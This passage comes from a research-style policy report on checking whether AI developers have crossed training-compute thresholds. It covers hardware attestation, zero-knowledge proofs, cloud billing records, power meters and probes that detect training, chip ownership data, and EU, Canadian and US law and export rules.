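NVIDIA's 2026 generation extends protection to a whole rack. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 Rubin chips and 36 main processors, and advertises a version for developers of the most capable models who rent whole machines. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists CoreWeave, Lambda and Microsoft Azure among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

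One rack is still far too small for a very large training run, which would need about 15 racks even with 4-bit numbers and more than 130 with 16-bit numbers. In a June talk, two NVIDIA engineers presented a way to extend protection across machines (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). They also said it is a challenge to prove that dozens of separate chips and switches form one trusted system, since an attacker might substitute one component for another or relay a component's responses from elsewhere. Support for several chips now exists, but attesting an entire frontier training run remains unproven.

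A developer could avoid running the whole job in protected mode by proving only a random sample of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model and want to check the work. During training, the provider records intermediate results and sends the customer their hashes. Afterwards, the customer picks random blocks of the calculation, and protected hardware repeats them and compares the results.

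A regulator could use the same method to check a developer's training log. If the developer had falsified 5% of the blocks, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false block about 95% of the time. Repeating an accurately recorded calculation may not give exactly the same result, because results can depend on the type of chip and on random variation in the hardware, so Jin and colleagues allow small numerical differences. A more important limitation is that the sample comes from the log, so it can show that the recorded training happened as described, but not that the developer recorded all of its training.

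### Trusting the chip maker

An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that signs it, so the regulator has to trust that NVIDIA and Intel designed their chips correctly and that nobody has stolen the signing keys. This is hard for outsiders to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary and highly complex, and the researchers had to piece together how it works before they could test its security.

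Attackers have beaten similar protections. Ansari describes repeated weaknesses in SGX, an earlier Intel system. More recently, researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines by recording traffic between the processor and its memory. With these keys, they could pass NVIDIA's attestation while running work on the chips without protection.

That attack requires physical access to the machine. A developer who rents from an independent provider doesn't normally have that access, so attestation is probably more trustworthy in a rented data centre than in one the developer owns. A foreign government might worry about the manufacturer and the provider as well as the developer.

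Some researchers would prefer chips with meters designed for regulation from the start. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider hardware that could report the amount of computation without exposing the model. They say that protecting it from tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, is an open problem. They also warn that a badly designed mechanism could itself leak trade secrets. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough to be useful.

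### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else, and it relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. In principle, a developer could prove that it trained a model in a certain number of steps while keeping the model and data secret, but for large models this takes too much computation to be practical.

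Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Instead of proving training, their own system proves how well a finished model predicts text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a text of 512 tokens, they estimate that a proof would take 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 chip for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They calculated these times from tests of the separate parts, not complete proofs.

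The overhead of producing such proofs has fallen quickly. Jin and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes per token for a 13-billion-parameter model on an older system. But a proof about a finished model's performance doesn't show how much computation went into the model, so it can't establish whether a compute threshold was crossed.

By a rough calculation, proving a full training run is still a long way off. Running a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations. If proving training took as long per operation as Liang and colleagues' system does, a proof for 10<sup>26</sup> operations would keep 38,200 A100s busy for about 800 years. Larger proofs are more efficient and newer chips are faster, but these gains would have to be enormous to make such a proof practical.

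Proofs about billing records would take much less computation, because they only require multiplying each of a few thousand rentals by its hours and peak speed and adding the results. A provider could prove within seconds that a customer's total exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> while hiding the rentals themselves. The proof would guarantee only that the provider did the sum correctly, so the regulator would still need another way to find out whether the provider had left any chips out of the records.

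## Whether an independent provider sees the run

A mobile operator has little stake in whether a subscriber stays at home, and operators together have records on nearly everyone. Cloud records can support a similar check only if large training runs take place on a provider's machines and the provider has nothing to gain or lose by reporting them. For most leading AI developers, at least one of these conditions isn't met.

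### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The data misses some owners, but it suggests a verifier could cover most of the world's AI chips by dealing with a few companies.

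The next table shows who was using the chips. Its figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which converts every chip into H100 equivalents based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
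| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Together they had access to about 2.9 million H100 equivalents, compared with 3.2 million for the three developers whose parent companies have their own data centres. So separate companies owned the chips behind slightly less than half of this computing power, though the wide ranges of these estimates mean the true share could be some way above or below that.

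The three in-house developers could exceed a compute threshold without renting any chips. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 38,200 H100s for 90 days, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had roughly 16 times that many.

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gave a total within 6% of the one in the table. Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between their AI labs and the rest of the business. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates DeepMind's share of Google's AI computing power at between a third and two thirds, based partly on a remark by Alphabet's finance chief that about half of that power served Google's cloud business in 2025.

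A verifier would have the same difficulty. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, both companies have an invoice. Google may charge DeepMind for chips in its internal accounts, but no other company has a reason to check those figures.

### Providers that compete with their customers

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to explain three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports what its staff learned. According to press reports and company statements, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The partnerships give the cloud providers significant shareholdings and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to exclude other providers.

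The partnerships also give the providers information that other companies may not have, including details of the developers' models and methods, finances, and customers' usage. The terms differ between partnerships, and some allow the partners to place engineers inside each other's companies. All three providers build their own AI models, and FTC staff warned that the providers might use what they learn to develop competing products. The staff did not report that any provider had done this, and they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

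The conflict remains. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warned investors about it in the filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors, shareholders and customers. They might put their own need for chips ahead of Anthropic's and "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029 from SpaceX, which also builds rival models.

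These ties give a provider conflicting incentives. A provider that owns shares in its customer has a reason to overlook an unreported run, because a fine or a delayed launch would reduce the value of those shares. A provider that competes with its customer has a reason to report the run, because it would benefit if a regulator held up the customer's next model. Amazon is in both positions with Anthropic, and it's hard to predict which interest would matter more to it.

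A provider's financial interest should distort billing records less than other evidence. The provider wants to be paid for every chip and the customer doesn't want to pay for chips it never used, so to falsify an invoice they would have to collude and disguise the payment. Deciding whether telemetry looks like training takes judgement, which a financial interest can influence more easily. A regulator could ask for the raw readings and classify them itself, but it would then learn much more about the customer.

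Developers are also looking for other landlords. Anthropic's filing describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners secure the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases what they provide. The first leases commit it to $125.2 billion in rent. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that new US sites will belong to Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Neither competes with Anthropic in building AI models.

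An investor of this kind is more independent than Amazon or Google but may know much less. It will know the size of the building and its power connection, but its access to records of each chip's activity depends on who runs the servers. A developer that wants to avoid its competitors' scrutiny has good reason to run them itself. Most of Anthropic's computing power will probably still come from cloud companies for some years, since it has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure, some of it in contracts lasting up to 20 years.

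### When the operator is the party being checked

When Google trains a model in its own data centre, Google holds all the records. This is like people under lockdown keeping their own location logs and handing them to the police. An honest log would be as informative as a phone company's, but the police could not tell which logs were honest.

As with bare-metal rentals, the party being checked could forge the chips' counters or replay old readings, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out. Confidential computing helps less here than in a rented data centre, because the operator also possesses the hardware.

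Several researchers therefore propose instruments that belong to the verifier. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues mention a meter on the power supply and an antenna, microphone or thermal camera beside the machines. They focus on power because every operation uses energy.

A verifier that relies on its own meter loses one of the main attractions of the phone method. Governments had mobility data within weeks because operators were already collecting it. Before getting any readings, the verifier needs a legal right to enter the building, people to install the meter, and a way to stop anyone tampering with it.

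### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, which was 97% accurate, used data from a probe clamped around the power cables of an H200 chip. The probe measured the magnetic field of the current ten million times a second. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces. For each of 17 language models, they recorded ten traces of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. The other 250 were of non-AI work and an idle chip. The classifier used 30 features of each trace, most of which described how fast the current fluctuated.

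The researchers chose settings that made a full training cycle fit into five seconds, so every training trace included a weight update, the step that stands out most. Slower cycles would need longer recordings. All the traces came from a single chip, so the study can't show whether the classifier works on others.

A verifier would only need to put probes on a sample of the chips. If training occupied a tenth of a cluster, 50 probes on randomly chosen chips would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one that was training. But somebody has to open the servers to install the probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

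Kimpson used a similar probe to check declared work, and recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The verifier needs temporary access to the operator's chip to make the recordings, but using recordings from that chip avoids the risk that a classifier built on other chips won't work on it.

One set of recordings teaches the program what permitted work looks like, and another determines how unusual a reading must be to raise an alarm. Kimpson showed that an honest mistake in assembling these sets can disable the monitor without anyone noticing. He left idling and the reading of prompts out of the first set but kept idling in the second. The program then rated idling as unusual, so the alarm threshold rose high enough to let it pass, and hidden training passed as well. The monitor missed all 188 episodes that the working version had caught, and it raised no false alarms, so a verifier could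 easily mistake the result for perfect compliance.

A verifier can find this fault by running some training itself and checking that the monitor flags it. In Kimpson's experiments, the working monitor flagged all of this training and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. The experiments used a model with 168 million parameters, about 1/2,400 the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so nobody yet knows how well the check works on large models spread over many chips.

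### A meter for the whole site

A meter on the cable that supplies a whole data centre is much easier to install than probes inside servers. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out what such a meter could detect.

The chips in a large training run draw less power while they exchange results (about 30% less in published measurements). They do this in step, about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm that serving a chatbot does not produce.

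The rhythm of training drifts because every cycle waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or their network links become congested. A test for one fixed frequency therefore soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and find which frequencies stand out in each. Their program then looks for a path from piece to piece that stays on strong frequencies without large jumps. A high score for the best path means one slowly changing rhythm was present throughout.

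In a test on simulated power readings, with 200 five-minute traces of training and 200 of permitted work, the program detected at least 96% of the training traces at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. The detection rate of a simpler test, which looks for a fixed frequency, fell from 98% to 59% with only slight drift. In other simulations, the program also detected every run that took up a fifth of the site's AI load.

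The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, each reading covers both the high and the low part of a one-second cycle, so the rhythm largely disappears and detection falls to 32%. Crusoe's cloud telemetry would be useless here because it takes a reading only every 60 seconds.

A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window means almost three false alarms a day, so the researchers also combine windows. They compare each window's score with 5,000 windows of permitted work and calculate p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. They keep a running total that starts at 1, multiply it by 1/(2√p) for each window, and raise an alarm when it passes 1,000. An ordinary window with a p of 0.5 shrinks the total by about 30%. A window that scores above all 5,000 multiplies it by 35, so two in a row are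 enough for an alarm after ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, this method raised three false alarms.

All these results are predictions, because data-centre companies do not share detailed power measurements of whole sites. The training simulation uses published figures, but the researchers had to design the chatbot-service simulation themselves and have not checked it against real readings, so the false-alarm rates are the least certain of the results.

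The meter also detects a regular schedule, which may not come from training. Running a large batch of test questions through a finished model can produce a similar cycle, as can servers that only read prompts. In the researchers' measurements, the power management of a single A100 chip produced its own rhythm.

The rhythm doesn't show how large a run is, which matters even more for a rule with a compute threshold. The meter would also detect fine-tuning and smaller training runs, which a site may be allowed to carry out. It would probably miss chips that only generate text for reinforcement learning, since their work resembles serving a chatbot.

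All three studies also tested operators who tried to disguise training. Disguising it lowered detection in some cases and often made the training slower or less efficient.

### How much computation a power reading can rule out

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues show that a verifier would get a poor estimate of a run's size from its energy use, because the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computation. On an A100, the most energy-intensive operations they measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, depending mainly on the number format and also on the values being multiplied.

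They assume that the operator has declared some work, that this work really ran in the declared format, and that the meter shows the total energy. They then ask how much undeclared work could also have run without pushing the total above what honest work might have used. As a share of the machine's capacity, the answer is at most

β = min[ h(r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>)/r<sub>hidden</sub> + b, (1 − h)γ ]

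where h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up. The most and least energy that one declared operation could use are r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub>, and r<sub>hidden</sub> is the least that an undeclared one could use. The term b allows for uncertainty about energy that does no arithmetic, such as an idle chip's power draw, and γ is the speed of the undeclared work's number format relative to the declared one. The first expression is a limit on energy and the second a limit on spare time.

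For 16-bit declared work on an A100, r<sub>high</sub> is 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), r<sub>low</sub> is 1.10 and r<sub>hidden</sub> is 0.51, while b is about 0.26 and γ is 2. The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. Both limits then equal 1.16, so the meter can't rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. This exceeds 100% because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations and the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast.

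This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that everything the verifier can't see is as unfavourable as possible at once. But in an experiment on a real chip, the researchers ran undeclared work equal to 41% of capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used. The true worst case for a meter alone therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

A verifier that knows more can exclude more. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

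| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden share it can't exclude |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as two tested language-model set-ups | 0.071 |
| The chip was in a working state throughout | 0.059 |

No verifier can meet these conditions today. Repeating the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran it, and no deployable method can determine that. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at around 1. The condition on undeclared work is an assumption about what the operator would want to run, which the verifier can't check.

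Even 0.059 may not be low enough for the largest developers. At peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 40,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. A hidden share of 0.059 would be 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, while a share of 0.41 would be 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. But with more than about 220,000 H100s, even a hidden share of 0.059 would exceed the threshold, and every developer in the ownership table had more than that. These figures are only a rough guide, because the measurements come from single A100s and Kimpson and colleagues do not give a bound for a whole site.

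When a developer runs its own data centre, counting the chips is probably a better way to set an upper bound on the total compute. An inspector who finds 5,000 H100s and no other chips can rule out a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP there within 90 days, just as a cloud provider can from its billing records.

### What each instrument gives away

A site's power meter produces a single series of numbers, so it exposes much less than telemetry from every chip, but it still reveals some competitive secrets. The level of power shows roughly how many chips are working, and changes in that level show when a run starts, pauses and ends. During a run, power rises and falls in a cycle whose length depends on the size of the model, how much data it processes at a time, and how the developer divides the work between chips. A rival could not work out any of these from the cycle alone, but might learn something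 from a change in the cycle between runs.

| | Site power meter | Probe on one chip | Chip telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the readings | Verifier | Verifier | Operator or cloud provider |
| Detail | One figure for the site, at least twice a second | Up to millions of readings a second | Several figures for each chip, often once a second or once a minute |
| Main secrets at risk | Scale and timing of runs | Design of the model | Scale and timing, plus each chip's activity and memory use |
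| Access needed | Main supply cable | Inside the server | Software on every server |

The probe is the most intrusive of the three for any one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that used various physical signals to recover a model's weights, and even text that users had typed. But a verifier doesn't need that much detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier performed almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256. A law that permits such probes could limit how often they take readings, and a site meter would need only a few readings a second.

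An advantage of chip telemetry that the table doesn't show is that, in a rented data centre, it can stay with the provider, and the regulator may receive only the word "passed". The verifier's own meter sends its readings straight to the verifier, which could be a foreign government under an international agreement. A developer might reasonably object less to Amazon holding detailed records than to a rival state holding a rough power curve.

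*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to limit what the verifier sees. Devices on every cable that carries data into or out of a site compute hashes of the traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes. The verifier can later pick some hashes and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the verifier. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random picks give the verifier a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

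Both sides have to trust that the devices send nothing except hashes. Cankaya and colleagues propose splitting the light in the optical cable that leads to the verifier, so that the operator sees everything the verifier gets. The same method might work for a power meter that transmits only an alarm. Their system exists only on paper, but they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. It is meant to prevent the operator from getting the results of a hidden run out of the site, and it can't stop the run itself.

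### Meters, inspections and interviews

Verification proposals rely on more than a power meter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification, including features built into chips, devices that monitor network traffic, and programmes for interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers. A verifier has to check that declared work is allowed and matches the operator's description, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared chips elsewhere.

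A site meter mainly helps to find undeclared work in a known data centre. It can't help find secret data centres, because the verifier can't install a meter in a building it doesn't know about.

The meter can be relied on only if inspectors confirm that it measures the whole supply and that no second cable bypasses it. While on site, they can also count the chips and make the recordings that a check like Kimpson's requires. Baker and colleagues suggest making these recordings on the verifier's own hardware, which would be less intrusive but would work only if the signal looks the same on the operator's machines.

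Interviews can reveal the purpose of a workload, which meters don't record. Suppose the meter at a site that has declared only chatbot service records a one-second rhythm for nine days in March. Because of the meter readings, an inspector knows to ask the engineers on duty what they were running on those days. They might say they were testing a finished model on a large batch of questions. That could well be true, and the inspector can ask to see the results.

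Staff may also lie to protect their employer or their jobs, and Kimpson and colleagues consider reliance on the operator's personnel a weakness of interviews. But a single employee willing to talk could reveal a data centre that has no meter.

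## What law and contracts let providers record and report

A company with revealing records can help a verifier only if it may lawfully use them for that purpose and share the result. Privacy law protects individuals, so it governed almost everything phone operators did with location data during the pandemic. It covers very little of what a cloud provider knows about a company, because it is mainly contracts and trade-secret law that protect a company's secrets.

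### Phone records in the EU

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 lets operators keep the data they need to connect and bill calls, but they must erase or anonymise it afterwards. They can use other location data only if they anonymise it or the user consents to its use for a particular service, such as local traffic news. Member states can make necessary and proportionate exceptions for purposes such as public security.

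In April 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued guidelines advising governments to prefer anonymous location data in the pandemic. Operators could give authorities location data only if they had anonymised it or, for some kinds of data, had the users' consent. Under the guidelines, data is anonymous only if nobody can reasonably single out a person, link two records about the same person, or infer something new about them. A phone trace with a code in place of a name usually fails the first test, while Hungary's daily totals for each settlement would easily pass all three.

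These rules limited what operators could hand over, but they gave governments no general right to demand it. Two newer EU laws give public authorities power to demand data. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, public bodies can require companies to supply data when they have an exceptional need for it, such as in a public emergency. They may demand personal data only in an emergency, and only if other data is not enough. They must also state their purpose and erase the data when they no longer need it.

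The Data Act does not give this power to bodies that investigate crimes or administrative offences. In a new pandemic, a health ministry could therefore demand movement counts, but the police could not use the power to find people to fine. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting the power to public emergencies.

The second law, a 2024 amendment to the EU's statistics regulation, lets statistical offices require data from private companies for official statistics. The regulation's confidentiality rules protect companies as well as people, and the offices can't pass on identifiable data for enforcement. An office might be able to use this power to measure how much AI computing Europe rents, but it could not tell a regulator which customer had crossed a threshold.

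### A complaint in Canada

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the collection and use of de-identified mobility data* (2023) deals with 12 complaints against the country's public health agency and health ministry. The complainants alleged that the agency had secretly collected data on 33 million mobile devices, but the agency said it had relied on data about just under 14 million people. The agency was interested in compliance from the start. According to a briefing by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2022), the government research centre that analysed the data wanted to know, among other things, whether people were obeying physical-distancing orders.

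The commissioner had to decide whether the agency had collected personal information. In Canadian law, information is personal if there is a "serious possibility" that someone could identify an individual from it, alone or combined with other available information. The commissioner held that removing names from location traces is not enough to prevent identification, and cited the study in which de Montjoye and colleagues singled people out from a few known points.

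But the agency's arrangement with TELUS, a phone company, had further protections. TELUS kept records of nine million devices on its own platform, with each identifier replaced by a hash. Seven government employees could view the records of single devices there but not copy them. They could download only counts that covered at least 20 devices, a full day and an area no smaller than a census subdivision, and TELUS checked the results before releasing them. The contract also banned attempts to identify anyone. A second supplier, BlueDot, provided counts based on location data from phone apps. Its minimum was five devices until January 2022, when the agency asked for 20.

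The commissioner concluded that these measures together left no serious possibility of identifying anyone, so the complaints were not well-founded. That seems right for the counts, but the commissioner overestimated the protection from hashing, describing it as nearly impossible to reverse. A single graphics card can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in under a minute, so hashes of phone numbers are safe only if the operator mixes in a secret key. The limits on access probably did more than hashing to protect people whose device records could be viewed. The commissioner also did not examine whether TELUS and the other suppliers had obeyed privacy law.

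The commissioner reasoned in part that identification was less likely because the health agency wanted broad trends and had no motive to identify anybody. That reasoning would not carry over to cloud providers, because someone enforcing a compute threshold would have that motive.

The commissioner also found that the government had not adequately informed the public. The government had pointed to a press release that did not mention mobility data and to a website that people had to find for themselves. But because the data was not personal, the Privacy Act did not require the government to be open about it or limit what the agency could do with it next. The main limits were in the contract, which allowed the agency to use the data only for the stated purpose and barred it from linking the data to other sources without TELUS's written consent. A lawyer quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Revamp of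 federal privacy law fails to fix deficiencies in current legislation* complained that companies can share such data "with whomever", without people's knowledge or consent.

### What protects a cloud customer

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, covers the name of the employee who manages a cloud account and the questions people type into a chatbot, but not the fact that the chatbot's owner rents 40,000 chips.

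The contract therefore matters more. Standard cloud terms protect customer content most strongly and give the provider more freedom with records of the service itself. A customer renting tens of thousands of chips can negotiate a confidentiality clause that also covers the size and dates of the rental. Such clauses usually allow any disclosure the law requires.

Trade-secret law adds some protection for information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The size of a planned training run would probably qualify. But the EU's trade-secrets directive does not override laws that require companies to disclose information to authorities, so it protects a developer much better against a leak to a rival than against a report that a regulator is entitled to receive.

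A provider takes a greater legal risk when it reports a customer voluntarily. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer computing services to the public from volunteering customer records to the government, even records that contain no content. The exceptions include the customer's consent, a subpoena or court order, and emergencies that threaten life. A voluntary US reporting scheme would probably need a consent clause in every large rental contract. But the Act allows providers to give the same records to private parties, so a developer has to rely on its contract and trade-secret law to stop a provider from telling a competitor.

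### Microsoft and an Israeli military customer

In September 2025 Microsoft used its business records to enforce its own terms against Israel's defence ministry. Four months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had reported finding no evidence that the ministry had broken those terms. For that review, the company interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm to help.

On 6 August The Guardian, citing several people, reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this. The company said the report contained new and precise allegations and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate them.

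In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story. The investigators had read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without looking at any of the ministry's content. These records contained information about how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and about its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services.

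A storage bill can't show what is in the files, and a large archive in the Netherlands could be an ordinary backup. The records were incriminating only when combined with The Guardian's allegations. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources included people outside Microsoft with information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. The case is good evidence that a provider can check a specific accusation without reading content, but not that it can discover a violation by itself.

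A compute threshold should be easier to check than a ban on mass surveillance, because billing records at least show the most computation a customer could have done. Whether a customer is conducting mass surveillance depends on what the data is and how the customer obtained it, and billing records don't show either.

The terms of service let Microsoft act without a court order, but they also left the decision to Microsoft, which was under pressure from its own employees. Another provider with identical terms might have protected a valuable customer instead. Microsoft also said it can't see what customers do on their own servers or in other companies' clouds. In June 2026, the company announced stricter checks on security customers around the world and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* ("After the storm over the IDF and 8200") (Adelson,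 2026).

### Who the customer is and what it computes

A reporting law can require a provider to check who its customer is, what the customer computes, or both. To check identity, the provider examines company registers, addresses and owners. To check computation, it estimates the size and type of the work from bills, telemetry or the customer's own description.

| Rule | Who has the main duty | Customer's identity | Customer's computation |
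|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Developers; cloud providers under a planned rule | Planned, for foreign customers | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| EU AI Act | Developers | No | Training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | Chip exporters and cloud providers | Yes | Training of closed models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
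| US chip rule, January 2026 | Chip exporters | Yes | Only for certain banned uses |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centres | Yes | Only to qualify for an exemption |

The 2023 order came closest to giving cloud providers the role that Heim and colleagues proposed. It required developers to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it directed the Commerce Department to require US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would require providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report such training within 15 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

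Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to have capabilities that bring extra safety duties. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose the risks the law is meant to address. The Act does not require cloud providers to report their customers' training runs.

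The AI Diffusion Rule would have made American providers ask about customers' identity and computation. Its threshold applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule, reproduced as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, warns cloud providers to be careful when they help a company based outside a list of approved countries to train such a model. The provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the model, and apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

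The two US rules of 2026 focus much more on identity. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The agency's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to list any intended cloud customers of the buyer that are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China, Russia or six other places. A Chinese cloud company that wants the chips therefore has to let the US government know which Chinese firms will rent them.

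The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons uses, and that cloud customers will not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. The rule is much stricter about testing the chips than about checking these assurances. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample from every shipment, but the exporter relies largely on the buyer for the customer list, and the buyer earns money from those customers. The agency says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the application by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

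In November the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to computing that Chinese companies rent outside China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Data centres have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

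Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is around 760 H100s. A Rubin chip scores 140,000 (35,000 × 4), so the threshold is 86 Rubin chips, slightly more than one rack.

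This threshold measures computing capacity, not the size of a training run. At 34% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, a fiftieth of the 2023 order's threshold. But a data-centre operator can apply the rule by counting chips, without knowing how busy they were or whether they were training. Multiplying by the number of bits also makes the choice of number format matter less, since an H100 gets the same score with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

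Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer over several linked sites. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips. Centres that already served them above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to get a licence if they want to continue.

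The licence requirement exempts one kind of computation, commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop. A data centre relying on this exemption needs some way to know that its customer is not training a language model instead. Chip counters might not distinguish the two, because recommender systems also need training. The centre may have to rely on the customer's declaration and check whether the telemetry contradicts it.

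The licence requirement depends on what an exporter or data centre knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out. A data centre therefore can't protect itself by refusing to ask who owns a customer. It is less clear whether the data centre must also study telemetry it already holds, and a cautious operator might prefer not to collect detailed readings that could later be used against it.

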